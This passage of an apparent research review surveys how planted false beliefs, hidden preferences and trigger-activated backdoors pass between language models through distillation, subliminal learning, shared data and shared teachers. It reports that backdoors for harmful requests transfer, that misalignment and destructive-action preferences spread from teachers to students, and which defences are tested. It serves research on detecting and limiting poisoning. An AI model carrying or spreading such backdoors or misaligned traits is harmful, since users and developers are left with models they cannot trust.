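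In the closest experiment with false facts, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used a method called grafting to transfer five of them between checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. On open questions, the receiving model's score for agreeing with the false facts rose from 10 to 82 out of 100, compared with 93 after direct training on documents. Both checkpoints were versions of Qwen3-14B, so the result provides little evidence about a student with different pretraining.

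There is also some evidence that true knowledge transfers through distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma teachers on questions from science tests. They then trained students from the same model family on each teacher's answers to general instructions from the Dolly dataset. A Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 57.3% on one test, ARC-Challenge, compared with 49.2% for a student whose teacher had not trained on it.

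This shows that the student learned something useful from answers about other subjects, but it may not have been facts. The teacher had trained on separate practice questions, so the student could have learned from it a better way of answering multiple-choice questions. Gemma students barely improved on this test. On GPQA, a harder test, all four students improved, but their teachers had trained on the test questions themselves. The small Qwen student gained 5 points, or ten questions out of 198, from an original score close to guessing.

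In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that student models from different model families than the teacher picked up the teacher's liking for a country or politician even after filters had removed references to it.

Distilling between model families is easier with the teacher's text than with its probabilities. Logit distillation compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so it is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. A developer who uses a competitor's model as a teacher will also often have access only to its answers.

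### Why backdoors often fail to pass on

Backdoor experiments, however, at first seem to show little transfer. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled Llama 2 teachers with six existing backdoors for harmful requests, each into a clean 7-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's probabilities. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of harmful requests, while the students complied with at most 5.7%. The teacher with the 93.3% rate produced a student with a rate of 2.0%.

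The triggers were rare strings that hardly ever appeared in the distillation prompts, so the students had almost no chance to see the behaviour. When De Muri and colleagues built triggers from words that are individually common, up to about 60% of attacks on the students worked.

Mansurov and colleagues found that students picked up a backdoor much more from their teachers' probabilities than from their written answers. The teachers refused to answer 99 to 100% of prompts with a trigger, and the distillation prompts did not show the students the backdoor. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to general instructions refused at most 3% of the time, while students trained on the probabilities for the same kind of answers refused between 19.0% and 85.5% of the time. These results are for the most effective of four triggers, again one made of common words. A word from such a trigger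 can slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing without changing the answer it writes.

Similarly, a belief could pass to a student through the teacher's probabilities. A teacher may correctly list the largest states as "Alaska, Texas and California" but have given "California" a raised probability just before writing "Texas". A student trained only on the list learns the correct order, while one trained on the probabilities also learns to give "California" some of that extra probability. Nobody seems to have measured this for a planted fact.

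These failures apply to beliefs only when no prompt touches the topic. For a belief about the size of Texas, asking which state is larger acts as the trigger, and people ask ordinary questions far more often than they type rare strings. On unrelated prompts, the belief may affect the teacher's outputs as little as an inactive backdoor does. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students picked up a teacher's general preference for destructive actions but not a preference that depended on a trigger phrase, though the teacher may have learned the triggered preference less well.

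### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the prompts

A student's backdoor doesn't necessarily come from its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled small students from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 teachers on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a rare two-letter string meant to cause a refusal. They also trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, using human-written answers and a fixed refusal wherever the string appeared.

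Each model's score is how much more often it refused after the exact string than after six similar ones. When the string came at the end of the prompt, the Llama students scored 0.91 with a teacher and 0.89 without one, and the Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77, so both could have learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone. The Qwen students needed the teacher, scoring 0.51 with it and 0.01 without it. When the string came at a random place in the prompt, the teacher also made a clear difference for Llama and Gemma.

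For Qwen, training on the teacher's text without its probabilities gave a score of 0.40, even though the 150 refusals were the same as in the training without a teacher. The benefit must therefore have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the style of a student's own model family is easier for it to imitate, which leaves more capacity for learning the few unusual examples.

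Studies of beliefs need the same control. If a student names California after distillation, it might have learned this from the teacher, from a false claim in the prompts, or from its own pretraining. A second student, distilled from a clean teacher on the same prompts, would separate the teacher's effect from the other two. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the clean students never advertised, so the other students' advertising clearly came from their teacher.

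Sumit and colleagues also found that students can be less selective than their teachers about what triggers a behaviour. With a randomly placed string, Gemma students refused less often than their teachers after the exact string (79% compared with almost 100%) but more often after wrong strings (26% compared with 14%). A student might similarly turn a teacher's preference for one Citroën model into a preference for the whole brand.

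### Conflicting results for on-policy distillation

Li and colleagues used a harmless formatting error to test the effect of reverse KL. They trained teachers from four model families to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their answers, an error the students almost never made. After 42 training steps, on-policy distillation with reverse KL had raised the students' error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. The rate rose by 13 to 23 points with forward KL, also on the students' own answers, and by 19 to 23 points with ordinary sequence distillation.

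Reverse KL delayed the error but didn't reliably prevent it. After 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students had acquired it. If a Qwen3 student already made the error in 0.11% of its answers, it reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps.

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They used reverse KL to distil teachers that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In the main comparison, the teacher and student were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and 2% of the prompts contained the trigger.

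| Method | Compliance with trigger | Compliance without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Logit distillation, forward KL | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Reverse KL on the teacher's answers | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The student's initial probabilities could explain the disagreement. A safety-trained model still gives some probability to a first word that begins a helpful answer, and on-policy distillation can increase it, whereas Li and colleagues' students gave almost no probability to ending a list early. The studies also used different tasks and training settings, so this explanation needs a direct test.

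If this is right, on-policy distillation could pass on a planted fact quite well, because many false claims are errors to which a model already gives some probability. If a small student gives "California" a probability of 5%, that is far above the 0.11% at which the formatting error began to spread. A claim that the student considers very improbable, or that requires an exact invented number, should pass more slowly. When Li and colleagues planted a wrong ten-token identifier, forward KL taught the student to stop using the real identifier but not to produce the teacher's wrong one, and reverse KL taught it neither.

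Filtering the student's answers may not help. Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer the student wrote during training, but the backdoor still transferred through the teacher's scores for the remaining text. They had more success with a defence that rewords a prompt and checks whether the teacher's probabilities change sharply, which cut compliance with the trigger from 89.2% to 15.0%. This defence works because rewording removes the trigger. It would probably miss a planted belief, such as that California is larger, because the teacher holds that belief however the question is worded.

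### Several teachers and a known starting point

A developer could average the probabilities of several teachers. If one gives "California" 70% and two others each give it 5%, the average is about 27%, and "Texas" leads again. A majority vote on written answers would have the same effect. Both defences fail if most of the teachers learned the same false claim.

Unlike users of a commercial assistant, the student's developer also has a copy of the student from before distillation. Asking both versions the same factual questions would show which answers changed. The developer should sample several answers to each question, because greedy decoding can hide an inherited error. Li and colleagues' Qwen3 students almost always gave complete lists under greedy decoding, even when their sampled answers were wrong as often as the teacher's.

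This finds only claims the developer thinks to ask about. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to reveal an unknown preference by distilling the difference between a suspect model and its base into a very small add-on. The add-on has too little capacity to copy every change, so it should mainly capture the most consistent one and exaggerate it. An automated auditor then questions the base model with the add-on attached.

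Researchers planted two preferences in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta, and chose versions that rarely mentioned either unprompted. One auditor identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions with the suspect model and in 70% with the add-on. For Fanta, its detection rate rose from 33% to 100%. A second auditor's rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

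Larger add-ons and full copies of the model did much worse. Talaei and colleagues attribute part of their success to the add-on's similarity to the instructions they had placed before the prompt to plant the preferences. A belief the student learned from thousands of answers may show up less clearly, and an isolated fact about Texas may change too few of the student's predictions to stand out from everything else it learned through distillation. The method also can't find a claim the student had already learned in pretraining, because the base model would contain it too.

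## Transmission through data unrelated to the belief

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* under another title in 2026) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from text with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. If a developer distrusts a teacher's beliefs about geography, deleting every prompt and answer that mentions an American state before training the student may therefore not be enough to keep those beliefs out.

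The teacher was an ordinary assistant with an instruction such as "You love owls" placed before each prompt. It continued sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers without the instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

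Preferences also passed through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned some teachers to be broadly misaligned. Students trained on numbers from these teachers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect varies with the model, the training method and the system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in one of the four models it tested. Nief and colleagues found transfer for more animals in Qwen when they changed the size of the added LoRA weights, but the effect vanished when they trained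 all the model's weights. One student they trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. They explain this with a theorem about two models that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The argument is easiest to follow for a squared-error loss.

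Suppose the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta$ that lowers its loss on the trait. On any input, its output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student takes a small step, with learning rate $\eta$, to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. That step and its overlap with the teacher's are

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

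The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Since $\Delta$ points in the direction that lowers the loss on the trait, the student's loss on the trait also falls or stays the same. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix $J_S$, so the overlap becomes $\eta\,(J_S\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta)$ plus a term for the gap between the two models' original outputs. This overlap can have either sign.

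A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Both start at zero. The model's score for "California" as the larger state is $a$, and its score for a particular number is $0.3a + b$. Planting the claim raises the teacher's $a$ to 1, so its number score rises to 0.3. A student trained only to match that number score ends at about $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.28$. Its score for "California" has gone up, although it never trained on a question about states. If the student's number score were $-0.3a + b$ instead, the same training would lower $a$ to about −0.08.

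The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights, that the trait comes from one small gradient step, and that the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. Most experiments violate these assumptions. Instructing a teacher to love owls doesn't change its weights, and students train for many steps on sampled text. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the overlap lasts beyond the first step. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped cause the transfer, but this isn't guaranteed to happen in a language model.

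### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) test the role of a shared starting point between teacher and student most thoroughly, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small base models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, some of which differed only in their random initial weights or in the order or content of their pretraining data. They fine-tuned teachers to have a favourite animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted a student as a success only if it was more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

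| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different random start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the "same model" rows meet the theorem's condition, because models with the same random start move apart during pretraining. Transfer in the other rows was too frequent to be chance, so a shared start isn't necessary. But the median gain between models with different starts was 4 to 44 times smaller than within a single model, and these medians exclude the many students that did not succeed. In the Pythia experiments, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that the students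 got worse at predicting ordinary text.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect isn't due only to LoRA. In a larger test, though, *Beyond Owls* found no transfer from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. The teacher had trained on counting letters, and the student learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a student of a teacher without that training.

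Traits transferred between different models more easily through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to plant a preference for bears in the teachers, and screened the students' text for words about bears. The preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between two generations of Qwen.

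However, the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at every position, even when the text is about something else. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss stopped nearly all transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of this transfer therefore comes from data related to the belief, similar to the earlier case in which a teacher writes "Texas" but gives "California" a raised probability.

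### How numbers could carry a preference

One explanation, token entanglement, is that a model's vocabulary links certain numbers to certain animals, so making a number more likely also makes the linked animal more likely. If so, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter, and training without the linked numbers should prevent transfer. Neither prediction has held up well in instruction-tuned models. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer also continued when Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens without such links.

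Small base models gave a different result. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of an answer. The replacement data still produced 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. In a test with a favourite number instead of an animal, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that links between tokens caused some of the transfer but were not the main cause. Part of the disagreement may be about what "link" means. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that the term can mean at least four things, including that the probabilities of two tokens tend to rise together in a model's outputs or that their output vectors are similar.

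Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. If this is right, most of the data is harmless, and ignoring those positions should stop the transfer. Nief and colleagues report that ignoring them did stop it.

Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's hidden states to shift its behaviour in a particular way. They also found that the student learns a similar vector from such positions. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's change in the direction of that vector removed more than half of the trait.

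The account also predicts which traits will transfer. If adding the vector to the original model doesn't make that model favour an animal, students shouldn't learn to favour the animal either. This was true of all four animals for which the vector had no effect, including raccoons and giraffes. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect on the original model and the students' learned preference correlated at 0.75. The account also predicts weak transfer between different models, because they represent the same concept in different directions.

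*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several of these ideas in 12 experiments with a Qwen model. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. A measure of how far the teacher's instruction shifted the teacher towards linked tokens correlated with transfer at only −0.04 to 0.29.

A single steering vector can't explain all of this transmission. *Beyond Owls* trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary mathematical function. The teacher then wrote word lists and general answers, from which the researchers removed all digits. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best steering vector did about as well as the student on ordinary inputs (39%),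 but on inputs halfway between the training values it accounted for only 11%, compared with 29% for the student.

### Paraphrases and neighbouring traits

The unrelated data can also be ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model judged faithful and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When the animal was the dolphin, the copy's preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a copy trained on paraphrases written without the instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

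Sentences that insulted the animal transmitted the preference about as well. Faithful paraphrases of claims that dolphins are vicious bullies raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Correct content in a teacher's text may therefore not offset what the teacher passes on through its word choice.

This kind of transmission is less of a concern when a model rewrites web pages for pretraining, because a new pretraining run normally starts from fresh random weights and so the two models don't share a starting point. The risk is greater in post-training, when a developer uses an assistant's answers to fine-tune the same base model the assistant was made from.

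A student may also end up with a trait close to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong found that training on data from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 tests. Each test had 30 candidate traits, so by chance it would have come first in about 30 tests. Related traits often rose together, which is hard to reconcile with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). That paper treats the teacher as essentially a random network, in which case data from a teacher that loves lions need not resemble data from one that loves tigers.

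A student may pick up the topic of its teacher's opinion more than the opinion itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students whose teachers hated owls or crimson almost never named owls or crimson as favourites, but gave them a higher log-probability than the base model did. The students' internal representations of unrelated images also shifted towards the animal or colour, whether the teacher loved or hated it.

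### Whether a planted fact could spread this way

No published study seems to have tested subliminal learning with a specific false claim, and results for animals, colours and general dispositions are a poor substitute. A vector that makes a model favour "California" might make it give that answer more often to many questions, such as where to go on holiday, without changing what it believes about the states' areas. Researchers testing the Texas claim would have to ask about both the states' areas and unrelated topics to distinguish a false belief from a general preference for the word.

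More specific behaviour can transfer, at least weakly. *Beyond Owls* trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, which they did 95.5% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's. Training on only the sampled numbers required 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and students then answered in French for at most 17.0% of prompts with a woman's name. When the teacher had learned the arbitrary function, students trained on sampled text learned only the format of the answers. Sampled text did transfer letter counting, which the model could already do to some extent, and raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A claim the student already half believes may therefore transfer more easily than a new one, although these tasks also differ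 in other ways.

The teachers' traits in these experiments were also much stronger than a planted belief would probably be after post-training. In one test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the instruction made a model name its animal 98% of the time. Graf and colleagues' largest poisoned model kept a shift of only 2.6 percentage points after fine-tuning. If a student acquires only part of that shift, a 60-question test would not detect it.

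None of this work appears to involve a trait planted in pretraining. The closest is the preference for bears, which Tang and colleagues added to finished base models with synthetic documents. Putting the statements about bears at the start of each document instead of the end left the teacher about equally biased but substantially reduced transfer to students. Measuring the belief shift in a teacher would therefore not show how much of the belief it passes on.

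More fundamentally, pretraining is different because every assistant built on a base model starts with the claims in it. If the Texas claim is in the base model, a student from the same family doesn't need to learn it from the teacher. Subliminal learning would matter mainly when members of the family have diverged. For example, a developer might correct the claim in a new assistant, then train that assistant on maths solutions written by an older, uncorrected version. The two models have nearly the same weights, and one of the differences is the correction. By the reasoning behind the theorem, training on the maths could partly undo it. Researchers could test this by correcting a claim in one copy of a model and training that copy on unrelated text from an uncorrected copy.

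### Limiting and detecting the transfer

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to block the transfer with a method they call liminal training, which penalises a student for moving away from its base model's predictions. The penalty starts strong and gradually weakens. The table shows averages over five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

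| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in probability of the teacher's animal, number data | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| The same, maths reasoning data | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain in maths accuracy | 23.0 points | 22.2 points |

Some models differed widely from the average. A Gemma model still gained 4.1 points from the maths data, down from 13.3, and a Llama model lost about 7 points of its improvement in maths. Rewording the prompts or freezing the early layers worked less consistently. Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training weakened the overlap between gradients in their digit classifier but did not stop the transfer. Liminal training would also have no effect on a belief from pretraining, because the base model that anchors the student already has that belief.

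Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a way to find the trait before anyone trains on the data. Their method searches for the system prompt that makes the base model most likely to produce that data. For number sequences from Qwen teachers, the prompt it found named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also recovered the trait from some datasets that had no effect on an ordinary student.

The method finds what distinguishes the data from the model's normal output, so, like Talaei and colleagues' add-on, it can't reveal a belief the base model already has. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt, and a belief learned from thousands of documents may be even harder to express as a prompt.

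A student from the same model family as its teacher may therefore still inherit the claim after a filter deletes everything about American states from the teacher's output. Filtering should work better when the two models come from different families, where the evidence for transfer through sampled numbers is weak. But a filter can still miss subtle associations in ordinary prose, which may be how preferences crossed between families in Draganov and colleagues' experiment.

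## When several models share one planted belief

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer about whether Texas or California is the larger state can put the question to two others. If all three give California as the answer, the strength of their agreement as evidence depends on whether the models could have learned the claim from the same source.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose each model affirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three affirm a true claim with a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and a false one with a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125. Their agreement then favours truth by

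$$\frac{0.729}{0.000125} \approx 5{,}800 \text{ to } 1$$

Now suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that someone planted it in all three models, and that a model with the planted claim always affirms it. The ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.729}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.000125} \approx 7 \text{ to } 1$$

The risk of planting now accounts for nearly the whole denominator. A single model with the same 10% risk would give a ratio of about 6 to 1, so the second and third models add very little. A fourth model that could not have learned the claim from the same source would multiply the ratio by 0.9/0.05 = 18, raising it to about 131 to 1.

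Much smaller risks still lower the ratio considerably. With a 1% chance of common planting it is 72 to 1, and with a 0.1% chance it is about 650 to 1, a ninth of the original figure. But a planted belief may be weak after post-training. If each poisoned model gave the planted answer only half the time, independently of the others, a 10% risk would leave a ratio of 58 to 1.

The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. If only one in ten claims of this kind is true, agreement between three independent models makes the claim 99.8% likely. The 10% risk of planting lowers that to about 45%.

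Models can also be partly dependent. If the errors of $n$ models correlate at $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$ times that of a single model. For independent models it would be $1/n$, so the effective number of independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, their errors correlated at 0.591 across models. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.69.

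Because the error correlation is averaged over many questions, it can be low even when the models share a planted claim. Suppose three models each get 5% of 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent except on one question, where an attacker has planted the same false answer in all three. Their errors correlate at only about 0.02, and the formula gives 2.9 effective models. On the planted question, though, all three give the same false answer, so they should count as no more than one model.

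### How models come to share a claim

Many developers take pretraining text from the same public web archives, so one author's pages can end up in several companies' training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced text from the Chinese state. They collected about 730,000 news articles that the government had scripted or selected, then searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, an open training corpus. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the matching documents.

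Outsiders have to look for traces of such text in the models when the training corpora are undisclosed. Waight and colleagues took 20-word phrases distinctive of the state's articles and gave commercial models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web text. A correct completion suggests that the phrase was in the training data, but it doesn't show which site the phrase came from or whether the model would repeat its message to a user.

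Waight and colleagues tested the effect on answers by giving a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further pretraining on scripted articles, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered Chinese questions about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment measured attitudes to a government rather than belief in a false fact. The researchers think any influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional.

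In languages with little text online, one kind of source can supply a much larger share of the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb collections of web text. They made up as much as 17.8% of the data for Uyghur. Models from unrelated companies could agree in Uyghur because state media wrote a large share of their training text.

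Researchers could check whether a shared claim came from certain web pages by testing a model trained without those pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The developers know of no earlier model with this kind of filtering. If their model lacked a claim that competing models all shared, the filtered pages would be a likely source, though the models also differ in other ways. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

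Companies can also build their assistants on the same open base model, in which case a claim may be in all of them from the start. The simplest test is to ask the base model about the claim, then compare the assistants built on it with assistants built on other base models. Assistants that share a base model may not all state the claim, because post-training may have weakened it more in some than in others.

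When a company doesn't disclose what its model was built on, mistakes shared with another model can be a clue. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and a model from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%. Those two missed about 3,100 of the same questions and chose different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Some common ancestry seems very likely, but the answers don't show whether the models share a base model, a teacher or training data.

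A model's national origin is a poor guide to what it has learned. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open-weight models on Russian disinformation and found that the training text, its languages and the prompt format mattered more than a model's supposed origin. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model resisted it most.

A shared teacher is harder to detect because a developer may use one without saying so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using its Claude models as teachers without permission. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

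Anthropic bases its accusation on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, and Anthropic uses the accusation to argue for export controls it already supported. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three developers had responded publicly when the article was published.

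If the accusation is correct, models from three companies share a teacher. But few of the companies' prompts to Claude would have brought out a false belief about Texas, because most of the prompts Anthropic describes were about coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. A grader that believed California was larger than Texas could reward a student for agreeing, unless the grader's instructions included the correct answer.

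Public synthetic datasets can have the same effect without any secrecy, since any developer can download them. If several student models hold a claim that their own base models do not, and a common teacher or public dataset contains it, that would be evidence that the claim came from that source. Searching for matching sentences could fail among models of one family, because a preference may also pass between them through unrelated text.

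Invented details are better evidence of a shared source than the false claim itself. Two models could each name California through separate mistakes, but they are unlikely to both give Texas an area of 121,500 square miles, the figure from Zhang and colleagues' poisoned model, unless they share a source. A model that names another company as its maker may have trained on outputs from that company's models, but this is weaker evidence, because it could also have learned the wrong name from chatbot conversations that people post on the web.

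### Shared mistakes that nobody planted

Models often give the same wrong answer even when no attacker has planted it. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The lower rows give the increase associated with each feature, in percentage points.

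| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average of all pairs | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, models' accuracy made a much larger difference to how often they shared mistakes than their company did. The best models from three companies may therefore be less independent of each other than three weaker models. Part of the accuracy effect could come from errors in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the analysis will count this as a shared mistake.

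A more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote was wrong on about 14% of questions that some model had answered correctly.

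*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But some of the correlation between the models would exist regardless of how they were trained. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same error.

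Choosing a model from another family doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a judge's verdicts with a second system's gained 10.0 percentage points when the two systems' errors were least alike and 3.0 when they were most alike, though the study compared only six such systems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

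A developer who wants independent checks therefore has to measure how models' errors overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), the most accurate models would form the best group if their errors were independent, but when errors overlap, a more varied group of less accurate models can do better.

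A false answer shared by several models is weak evidence of an attack, because models make many of the same ordinary mistakes and some of those will happen to suit a propagandist.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The closest real case is the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated these claims 33% of the time. The questions covered 15 false stories, according to The Decoder.

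Several chatbots may have repeated the same stories because the network got into several companies' training data, or because the chatbots searched the web and repeated pages they had just found. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network's target as the chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits the second explanation.

In an academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each several times from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. They concluded that the main cause is data voids, topics with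 so little reliable coverage that a search mostly finds propaganda.

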